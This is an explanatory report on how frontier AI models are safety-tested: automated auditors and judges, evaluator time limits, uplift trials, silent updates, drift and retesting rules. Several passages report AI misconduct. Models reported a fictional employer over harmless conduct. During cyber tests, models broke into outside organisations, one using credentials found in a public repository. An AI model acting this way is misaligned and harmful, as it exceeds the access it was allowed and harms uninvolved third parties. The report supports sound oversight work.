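If people can't read everything or imagine every scenario, the obvious solution is to have AI do it. Petri automates much of the process. A person writes a short instruction, such as the outline of the hospital scenario. An "auditor" model then invents the details, plays the users, and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. If the tested model refuses a request, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A "judge" model then extracts the important passages from each transcript and scores it on 36 scales, including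 deception of the user and self-preservation. People sort the transcripts by score and read the most interesting ones.

Anthropic says its researchers spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning, and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. This is a single case reported by Petri's developers, and the researchers already knew what they wanted to build the second time.

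The tool also runs more tests than a small team could. For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and as judge. That produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each tested model. Some findings would have been hard to predict. For instance, models sometimes tried to report a fictional employer for conduct that the documents described as harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean.

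Anthropic's checks of the judges gave mixed results:

- When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85.
- GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did.
- OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give either the lowest or the highest score, and underrated worrying transcripts.

As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the tested model in about 10% of transcripts. Anthropic advises users to calibrate the judge against a small set of transcripts that people have read. It also recommends comparing models with each other rather than relying on absolute scores, because each score averages over many scenarios that weren't designed to bring out the behavior being scored. In October 2025, the team found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so people still had to supply the ideas.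 Newer models may be better at this.

Bloom, a second Anthropic tool, measures one behavior in depth, while Petri searches widely. A researcher specifies a behavior, and Bloom generates many scenarios to estimate how often it occurs and how severe it is. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that the tool's scores correlated strongly with their own hand labels and reliably separated ordinary models from ones that developers had deliberately misaligned. They also published results for four behaviors on 16 models. This evidence is useful, though it again comes from the people who built the tool.

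In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3.0, released with the handover, incorporates Bloom. An add-on called Dish can run tests with the instructions and scaffold a model has in real use. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute relies heavily on it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs has since released smaller updates, including one that lets testers add their own instructions for the judge.

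### How many human labels an AI judge can save

Judges are the part of these tools whose limits researchers understand best. A judge that grades multiple-choice answers by comparing them with its own will mark a better model's right answer as a mistake whenever the judge gets that question wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (published at ICLR 2025) that this can reverse a ranking. They created artificial models that were strictly better than Claude Sonnet by correcting some of its errors on MMLU. When GPT-4, which is 84% accurate on this test, judged the improved models, it ranked them in reverse order.

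A comparison between two models can still be accurate if the judge's scores for both are off by the same amount. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found cases of this in law and engineering questions, where the estimated difference between two models was accurate only by luck.

People can correct a judge's bias by labeling some of the answers themselves. Let the judge grade a very large number of answers, and let people label a random sample of *n* more. The corrected estimate is

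estimate = judge's average score + average of (human label − judge's label) over the *n* answers

The second term removes the judge's average error. But the testers have only *n* labels from which to estimate that error, so the result is still uncertain. With the best weighting of the correction and unlimited judge scores, the gain over using the human labels alone is

gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. A gain of 2 means that *n* human labels plus the judge give as precise an estimate as 2*n* human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better under the same conditions.

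They then prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge's rate of agreement with the correct labels is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's pass rate. The gain is then at most 2, however many answers the judge grades. When judging is about as hard as answering, these conditions describe a judge weaker than the model it grades, which is the usual worry with a new model.

The proof assumes that every label is pass or fail, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. A similar limit holds for the correction method above when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts. The limit rises as the judge improves. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the maximum gain is 4.

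In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the gain from pass-or-fail judges was below 2, and often well below, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on which models testers use.

Safety tests can easily meet this condition, because the "pass rate" is the share of safe answers, which is often close to 100%. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, and a judge classifies both safe and unsafe answers correctly 95% of the time. The judge correctly flags 0.95% of all answers as unsafe and wrongly flags another 4.95%, for a total of 5.9%. Its raw estimate is almost six times the true rate, and about five out of six flags are false. The judge's 95% accuracy is lower than the model's 99% pass rate, so the limit applies. The gain is only a factor of about 1.17, so 1,000 human labels with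 unlimited AI grading give about as precise an estimate as 1,170 human labels alone.

A less accurate judge also needs more human labels before the correction helps. A formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) implies that the number needed to reliably reduce the bias grows about tenfold as the judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%.

Testers can get around the limit by choosing which answers people read. In the example above, they could have people label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers, then weight the results by how common each group is. By the same arithmetic, this estimate is about as precise as one from five times as many randomly chosen labels. Dorner and colleagues mention selective sampling as a way to do better than their limit, though they expect only a modest improvement.

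The limit also doesn't apply when judging a task is much easier than doing it, because the judge can then be more accurate than the model it grades. For example, checking which credit card an agent used takes far less skill than booking the trip.

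## How long testing takes and how long evaluators get

Reading transcripts and labeling answers take time as well as money, and an evaluator working toward a release date may run out of time first. More money speeds up some of the work. If a test consists of 3,000 separate rollouts, renting ten times as many machines cuts the running time to about a tenth. But other steps have to happen in order. Evaluators need the first results before they can adjust a scaffold in response, and they can't test a fix until the developer has made it.

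If parallel work is measured in machine-days, then roughly

testing time = sequential work + (parallel work ÷ number of machines)

Adding machines shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves the first unchanged. Engineers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program can run on more processors.

### A three-week test and a five-day test

Before outside evaluators can use a model, they and the developer have to agree on what access the evaluators will get, how they will protect the company's secrets and what they may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, reports that the two sides almost always negotiate these terms privately, one contract at a time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues,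 2026) suggests that common standards would shorten these negotiations.

The calendar below is invented. It shows how an outside group might test a new model's hacking ability in the 15 working days after it gets access, and what the same group might manage in five.

| Step | Three weeks | Five days |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the scaffold and do a trial run | Days 1–2 | Day 1 |
| Run the existing tasks | Days 3–4 | Days 2–3 |
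| Read transcripts to learn why attempts failed | Days 5–6 | Day 4, a sample only |
| Improve the prompts and tools | Days 7–9 | Dropped |
| Run the tasks again, with repeats | Days 10–11 | Dropped |
| Read the new results | Day 12 | Dropped |
| Report to the developer, which makes a fix | Day 13 | Day 5, report only |
| Retest the fix | Day 14 | Dropped |
| Write up the findings and have colleagues review them | Day 15 | Dropped |

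Machines do most of the work on five of the 15 days (3, 4, 10, 11 and 14). Doubling the number of machines would save two and a half days, and even unlimited machines would leave ten days of work. A larger staff could divide up some of the reading, but people would still have to finish reading before improving the tools.

In the five-day version, the group gets one set of results from a scaffold built for older models. It can report what the model did, but it can't tell whether the failures came from the model or the scaffold. If it finds a serious problem, no outsider will check the developer's fix before release. Neither version is long enough for an uplift trial, which requires recruiting people and waiting while they do the task.

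### How much time evaluators have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported six months of testing for OpenAI's GPT-4 but only days for its newer model o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. In July 2026 Axios reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Both reports rely largely on unnamed testers. Lawrence Chan told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' good side, which gives them a reason to stay anonymous. But readers can't tell which tests the sources had in mind or how typical those tests were.

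*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects testing times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table shows some of these times.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
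| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures show that evaluators often get very little time, but not that the time has fallen steadily from months to days. METR had longer with GPT-5 than with the two OpenAI models it tested around the turn of 2025. But the UK institute had less time with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, including a weekend, and then four business days with GPT-6 Astra. Many developers don't disclose testing time, so the listed models may not be typical.

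The Financial Times may also have compared two different things. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4, but didn't say how long each one had the model. METR had o3 for two or three weeks, which is longer than "days", though other testers may have had less time.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can speed up the runs and some of the reading, but it helps less with a slower kind of test that the Financial Times also asked about. In these tests, a developer trains a model further to see how much it could help with a biological weapon. They require specialized data and outside experts as well as the extra training. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the newspaper reported that it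 had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires this further training and that it follows best practices. That answer doesn't show that faster testing covers the same dangers.

A developer also needs time to act on what the evaluators find. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7. Even with this unusually long test, OpenAI had six days to fix any problems and retest the model.

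### Limits and faults in the connection to the model

Outside evaluators usually access an unreleased model through an interface that the developer runs. The developer may set a rate limit, which caps how many requests or tokens evaluators can send in a given time. Axios reports that researchers often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach the limit.

A developer's rate limit can force evaluators to run test attempts one after another instead of at the same time, and renting more machines doesn't raise the limit. With a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, testing one model on the UK institute's main cybersecurity set can take up to 17.75 billion tokens. If the developer permitted 2 million tokens a minute, using the full budget would take about six days of nonstop running, or about a month if five groups shared the connection equally. The actual time would be shorter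 because many attempts end early.

Brundage and colleagues list other obstacles that evaluators meet:

- Some faults in the interface appear only after hours of running.
- Very large, slow models can exceed the time that the system allows for an answer.
- Developers introduce new settings without warning, which can break the evaluator's software.
- When its servers are busy, a provider may substitute a weaker model, or a compressed one that computes with less precise numbers, without telling the testers.
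- A developer may update the model during the test, which makes the earlier results invalid.

Evaluators often can't verify whether the model has changed. If results improve between two runs, they might credit their better prompts when the cause was an update to the model. Brundage and colleagues give no figures for how often these problems happen. Where they lacked published sources, they relied on their own experience. Several of them work for organizations that test models, so they are well placed to know the problems, but such organizations would also benefit from better access.

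These faults do more damage when time is short. A fault that spoils a two-day run wastes about 13% of the working days in a three-week test. In a five-day test it wastes 40%, and there may be no time to repeat the run.

### What longer access buys

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing benchmarks and basic red teaming, which often find only the obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the particular model or rerun tests that failed. Longer access gives them time for all of these, and for enough repeated runs to make the statistics reliable. They are then less likely to miss a dangerous ability, and less likely to overstate one because they can check whether a surprising success happens again.

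Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26, ahead of a release planned for February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model on schedule.

Brundage and colleagues propose several levels of audit. The most basic typically takes a few weeks and mainly involves sending questions to the model. They expect this audit to find dangerous abilities that appear under standard methods, but not those that require sophisticated techniques to draw out. The next level takes months and adds internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the model's inner workings. Auditors could then repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether it had published only the favorable results. Brundage and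 colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the basic audit and $1 million or more for the longer one.

Better access can partly make up for limited time. For example, evaluators who can see the probability of each possible next token need fewer samples to get a precise result. Internal documents help less when time is short, because evaluators may not be able to read them all.

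Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer access has drawbacks. The developer needs staff to supervise the work, the release may be delayed, and the model may change so much during the test that the results no longer apply to the released version. They also assume that the number of evaluators stays the same, so a longer test means more hours of expert work. A larger team might get some of the same benefit in less time. They based their argument on published reports and discussions with experts, and didn't measure how many more problems each extra week would uncover.

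### A biology trial that ended after its models were out of date

Uplift trials are among the slowest tests, because participants need time to learn and work. Hong and colleagues ran one from June to August 2025 with 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned each novice to work with help from AI models or with only the internet.

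The AI models made no significant difference to the main result. About 5.2% of the people with AI help (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those without it. With numbers this small, the trial could not rule out a modest effect in either direction. The group with AI help did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

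Hong and colleagues published the trial in February 2026, about six months after it ended. By then Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The result was still good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but it couldn't show that the newer models were just as unhelpful to novices.

A finding that a model gives little or no help goes out of date faster than a finding that it helps substantially. If the trial had shown that the 2025 models helped novices a great deal, most people would have expected more capable successors to help at least as much, unless better safeguards prevented it. Because the trial found no clear effect, the question has to be tested again with each more capable model. More money could have paid for more participants and a more precise answer, but it couldn't have shortened the time cells take to grow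 in the laboratory.

### How accidents in testing slowed testing down

In the summer of 2026, safety tests themselves began to cause harm. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Axios reports that this happened during safety testing. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations on July 23. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic disclosed a week later that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organizations. It later resumed the evaluations.

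During a halt of this kind, a developer with a new model has to wait, rely on its own tests or release the model without that evidence. Reviewing old runs also takes staff time. Anthropic's review covered more than six times as many runs as the $40,000 leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues built. The company may have automated much of the search, but people still have to work out what happened in the suspicious cases and contact the affected organizations.

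Other companies found similar problems. On August 5 Meta reported that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test by the security firm Irregular, because an error in the set-up had let the model reach the internet. In September Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a test of its hacking ability. In two cases it had used passwords and other credentials it found in a public repository.

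To prevent such accidents, testers have to check that the practice network is sealed off before a run, then watch the model and be ready to stop it. The run can't safely begin until the check is done, so testing takes longer. Chan told Axios that tighter isolation and monitoring help, but that it is hard to build a secure enclosure for a system much smarter than its builders. If he is right, safety checks will take up a growing share of testing time as models improve.

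### Minimum testing periods

A rule could guarantee evaluators more time. In the passage miclchen quotes, the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organizations, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems.

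The Code has less force than a legal minimum, since companies can choose whether to sign it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* presents it as one way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the European market. They also run lighter tests during development, which don't have to meet the Code's detailed standards for evaluations. Charnock and colleagues treat the 20 days as a minimum for signatories, but the words "appropriate for most" allow a company to argue that its own case is different.

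By that measure, every test in the table above was too short, except possibly METR's test of GPT-5. METR got access exactly 20 business days before release, but the public record doesn't show whether it kept that access until then. Some of the other tests lasted fewer than 10 business days.

A minimum period also needs a starting point. If it starts with an early version, the developer can keep training while the evaluators work, but the evaluators may be testing a model that nobody will use. Starting with the final version makes the results more relevant to the released model but delays the release. A late fix raises the same problem because it changes the model. If the period restarts, the fix delays the release further, and if it doesn't, evaluators have less time to test the fix.

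The Code's 20 days apply to testing before a model goes on the market, but a company's own staff may already be using the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for earlier testing for this reason. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 11, 2026) proposes a fixed wait before internal use. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving many agents, very long tasks or memory, take longer to appear.

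Under this proposal, the developer could continue training during the wait. Annawang rejected a ban on further training partly because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The waits could also overlap. If a developer filed a new version every week under a 10-day rule, its staff could always use one between 10 and 17 days old. In an emergency, the auditor could release a particular version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

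Anthropic adopted a narrower rule that month, under which it will wait 14 days before using newly trained models in research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for laws that would require companies to assess the risks before they begin training or internal use, and would let regulators block either one, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Under such a law, whether a company could proceed would depend on the assessment's results. A fixed wait is easier to enforce because an auditor only has to check a date, but a company could wait 14 days without testing anything. The rule therefore also has to require testing and give evaluators working access.

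The AI Futures Notes post *Beware delaying public deployment* objects to rules that delay only public release. During the delay, the company can use the model to develop a more capable one. Outsiders then know less about what the best models can do, and the company has more power relative to everyone else. The post accepts that a delay probably reduces the misuse of dangerous models in the short term, but recommends against one unless the company also slows development and internal use. This objection applies more to the Code's kind of minimum than to annawang's, which covers internal use.

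Any wait also reduces a company's lead over competitors. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A rule that applied to all of them would leave their ranking mostly unchanged, but foreign developers could still catch up. He estimates that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 90-day wait would equal a quarter to a half of that lead. American companies should lose less than that under annawang's proposal, because they could keep training their models during the wait.

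## Why a result stops describing the model

A test result describes one set of weights, run with one scaffold, one set of safeguards and one compute budget, on one date. If any of these changes, people who still rely on the result are predicting how an untested system will behave. That prediction may be good, but it needs separate justification.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) suggests recording five things about any result: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Suppose an institute finds in March that a model completes 12 of 60 hacking tasks. The object is the March weights in the institute's scaffold, with the filters switched off. The population is the 60 tasks and the rule for choosing them. The conditions include a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the outcome is a completed task, and the period is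 March. In June a customer uses the same weights with the filters on, a web browser and 50 million tokens. The March score could understate what this customer's system can do because of the larger budget, or overstate it because of the filters.

### What changes after the test

The most obvious change is to the model's weights. A developer trains the model further and puts the new version into service, sometimes under the old name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced one such name, deepseek-chat, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered to programmers since May 2024. Over nineteen months, the name covered ten documented releases. Google tells customers that some of its model names always point to the latest stable version of Gemini.

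Developers can also change a model's behavior without altering its weights. They can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), adjust a filter, or send some requests to a cheaper model. Companies that host other developers' models can make such changes too. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default filter to GPT-5's answers that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same model can behave differently on the two services.

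New tools or a larger compute budget can extend what a model can do. A larger budget raised scores in the UK institute's cybersecurity tests. A tool can also fail to provide the safety people expect from it. Some sellers of legal research software advertised their products as free of invented citations, inferring from the models' use of trusted databases how the whole product would behave. According to Reynolds, Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

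Customers may train the model further. Some developers offer this as a service, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. A model's skills and refusals depend on the same weights, so training on a customer's data can weaken refusals that the developer tested. European guidelines use a computation threshold to indicate when such a change is substantial, but a small amount of training can be enough to weaken refusals, so the threshold may miss changes that matter for safety.

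A result could also go out of date because the model keeps learning while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and has limited ability to exploit security flaws. Over the next six months, it learns attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. Many users also object to its refusals and turn out to have a good purpose, so it learns to give way more often. Both findings are then out of date, even though nobody attacked CodeBot or decided to change it.

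Constant retesting would not fully solve this, because CodeBot could learn from the test conversations too. The post's writer suggests limiting how far a model may move from its tested state, logging what it has learned, and separating the parts responsible for safe behavior from the parts that learn. None of these ideas is fully developed. The problem is still mostly in the future, since the leading models don't yet learn this way at scale and the writer thinks that may be far off. When a current assistant remembers a user's name, it looks the name up in stored notes and its weights stay the same. The developer can delete a harmful note much more easily than it can remove something from the weights. Still, notes affect behavior, so the results of a test without them may not apply to the assistant people use.

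### Tracing a model back to its tests

Abraham and Bucknall investigated whether an outsider could tell which published tests apply to the model a company is currently serving. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience, without public disclosure linking it to a named version and a date. They examined nine developers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

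Their scorecard for developers has 29 questions in seven groups:

- whether customers can identify and keep an exact version
- whether the company publishes a log of changes
- whether the chatbot and the programmers' interface run the same model
- how the company retires old models
- whether its safety tests refer to particular versions
- whether outsiders can reproduce a result
- whether outsiders can monitor the model for changes

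Yes-or-no questions were worth 0 or 1 point, and numerical ones, such as the days of notice before a model's retirement, were worth up to 3. The maximum total was 37. One researcher scored all nine developers using public documents and ordinary customer access, and quoted a passage to support each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores. When every developer scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

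The developers averaged 16.4 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. For parts of the study, Meta's hosted service was open only to a preview group or a waiting list, which limited what the researchers could check. They scored the hosts on four separate criteria, and six of the seven hosts met three of the four.

| What an outsider could find | Developers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
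| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to stay on one exact version | 5 |
| A list of the exact version behind each general name | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to trace an answer from the model to the tests of that version | 0 |

Most of the developers publish safety results, but none lets outsiders confirm that those results came from the model now in service. For example, OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers can choose dated versions, such as the one from August 7, 2025, but the card doesn't specify which dated version produced the scores.

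Anthropic came closest, reporting in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released version. However, some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Using the highest score is a sensible way to look for the most a model could do, but that score may not describe the model customers get.

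Even when a report names the exact version, customers have to trust that the weights, instructions and filters behind the name are the ones the developer tested. Replicate offers a stronger guarantee by identifying each deployment with a hash, which an evaluator can record and later use to confirm that the deployment is identical. The hash wouldn't reveal a filter that another company had added around the deployment, but it shows that a fixed link between a test and a model is technically possible.

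Outsiders could also run their own tests, but six of the nine developers have terms that might stop them. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. The other five restrict use of their services for competing products, and a company could interpret that restriction to cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for benchmarking done in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight.

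The study measured what companies disclose, so its zeros don't show that any company secretly changed a model. Developers may keep exact records internally. The study also doesn't estimate how often silent updates happen, but it shows that customers would often have trouble noticing one. Although eight of the nine developers publish release notes, only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in the behavior of existing models.

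### Measuring drift

Outsiders can detect some changes to a model by asking it the same questions on two dates. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou used this method in their July 2023 paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, and reported that GPT-4 had correctly identified prime numbers 97.6% of the time in March but only 2.4% in June. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

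Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. They found that the March version called almost any number prime, while the June version called almost any number composite. The test had detected a real change in behavior but made it look like a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with both prime and composite numbers and still found a drop in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of it to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked, which is also a change in behavior.

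If a model starts refusing hacking requests, its score on a safety test for hacking may fall sharply while its skill stays the same. An attacker who gets around the refusals could still use that skill.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposed framework for running language models safely, define drift as the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions:

drift = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

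Here x is a request drawn at random from those the system receives, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the kinds of outcome that the old and new versions produce, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. In practice, testers estimate drift by running both versions on a fixed set of requests.

Suppose testers run 1,000 requests on both versions and 20 outcomes differ. Drift is 20/1,000, or 2%. The testers can't tell from that number alone whether the change was for the worse, as these four invented cases show.

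| The 20 changed outcomes | Drift | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The new version refuses 20 more harmful requests | 2% | Safer |
| The new version answers 20 harmful requests that the old one refused | 2% | Less safe |
| The new version refuses 20 more harmless requests | 2% | Less useful |
| The new version refuses 10 more requests and answers 10 that the old one refused | 2% | Same refusal rate, but the effect depends on the requests |

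Abbas and colleagues recommend using drift to find the requests that people should inspect. But some changes don't affect drift at all. If the old version gave a vague answer to a dangerous question and the new one gives working instructions, both count as having answered, so the drift is zero. Testers therefore have to score the content of the answers too.

Chance can also produce drift. Suppose a model refuses each of 40 borderline requests half the time, at random, and always treats the other 960 the same way. Two runs of the same version would then disagree on about 20 requests, which is again 2%. To measure how much drift comes from chance, testers have to run the old version twice and compare the results, which they can do only while the developer keeps it available. The sample size adds uncertainty too. If the 1,000 requests are a random sample, 20 changes are compatible with a true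 rate of about 1.3% to 3.1%.

### When an old result can stand for a new model

Running a full set of tests after every small change would be expensive and could discourage developers from making safety fixes. The EU's Code of Practice therefore lets a company rely partly on earlier tests if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

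For each kind of risk, the argument has four premises:

1. The reference model's risk is acceptable.
2. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause this kind of harm.
3. On quick benchmarks of general ability and of the abilities relevant to this risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model. The company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
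4. The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

If these conditions hold, the company doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. The European Commission also requires a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty about the benchmarks and the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete the assessments it skipped.

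The first premise can be weaker than it looks. A model can qualify as a reference by completing the Code's full risk assessment, but a model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without one. The company must know such a model well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable, which is a weaker requirement than having evidence that the risks are acceptable.

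The third premise raises the question of what Reynolds calls projectibility, which is whether evidence from tested cases justifies a conclusion about untested ones. A shared name or shared training is not enough to justify applying one model's results to another. Even two accurate findings may lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. In one of Reynolds's hypothetical cases, a benchmark predicts how often several legal research systems produce faulty drafts, and reviewers catch 90% of the faults overall. Combining these findings would underestimate the faults left after review in the highest-scoring systems' drafts, because those systems mostly fail by omitting an important case, which is hard to notice, while the others mostly invent citations, which reviewers easily catch.

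The argument for similar models has the same structure. The new model gets the same benchmark score as the old one, and the old model, with that score, passed a full safety assessment. To conclude that the new model carries the same risk, the company needs

Pr(harm | score, new model) = Pr(harm | score, old model)

That is, if the two models get the same score, they must pose the same risk of harm. A benchmark of ability can't establish this, because harm also depends on refusals and filters, which the fourth premise has to cover.

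A company might make a small update that trains an assessed model to stop refusing harmless questions about farm chemicals. As a side effect, the new version also answers one request that the old version refused, for help with a poison. The old version already had the knowledge, so the benchmark scores don't change and the third premise holds. The second premise holds too, because the company's risk scenarios already include someone who asks for a poison. Drift on a fixed set of 1,000 requests is 0.1% if the set happens to include this one, and zero otherwise.

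The argument now depends on the fourth premise. If the company had removed this refusal on purpose, it would know about the change and have to consider whether the risk had risen materially. But if nobody noticed the side effect, the company would know of no difference and could honestly apply the rule and skip the outside evaluation. Developers do miss side effects, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

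The rule is more reliable for limits on ability. If a smaller model scores lower than the assessed one on every relevant benchmark, it probably can't carry out attacks that the assessed model couldn't. Refusals can change while benchmark scores stay the same, so the company should rerun its refusal tests after every update, with several wordings of each request. Rerunning them is much cheaper than a full assessment. At the prices used earlier, 3,000 chat answers cost about $15 before grading.

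### When to test again

Developers can tie retesting to releases, to growth in training compute, or to the calendar.

| When to retest | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| At each release | Changes the developer treats as a new version | Silent updates and models in internal use |
| After a set growth in training compute | Gains from larger training runs, including before release | New tools, instructions and filters, and cheap further training |
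| On a schedule | Small changes that add up | Large changes between two test dates |

The Code combines these approaches. Companies do a full assessment before release, and another if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety, such as further training, new tools or more computation per task. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. A company must also update its report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, counts as similarly safe for every risk, or will have a more capable successor on the market within a month.

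Much depends on what counts as "material", a word Abraham and Bucknall would replace with three triggers. A large enough change in ability or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full reassessment. If the model's behavior on a large, fixed set of requests drifted past a chosen level, the company would have to update its documentation. Any change to the system prompt, filters, tools or routing would go into a disclosed log. They offer numerical thresholds only as examples. They also warn that a company could keep its model steady on the fixed set while the model's behavior changed on other requests, and suggest rotating the requests or giving trusted outsiders secret ones.

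Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each audit conclusion, such as the model version and safety settings, and withdraw or downgrade the conclusion if any of those conditions changed. They would review matters that change slowly, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger their own reviews, and automated monitoring of the live service would run continuously. This suits the problem better than setting a single date for all conclusions, but it requires companies to tell auditors about changes, and experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

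Anthropic has shifted between these rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers how it tests for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it applies. The first version, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computation. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from further training and new tools. The October 2024 version still treated a fourfold increase as a sign that a model was notably more capable, but lengthened the calendar interval to six months. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, relies more on the calendar and calls for Risk Reports every three to six months.

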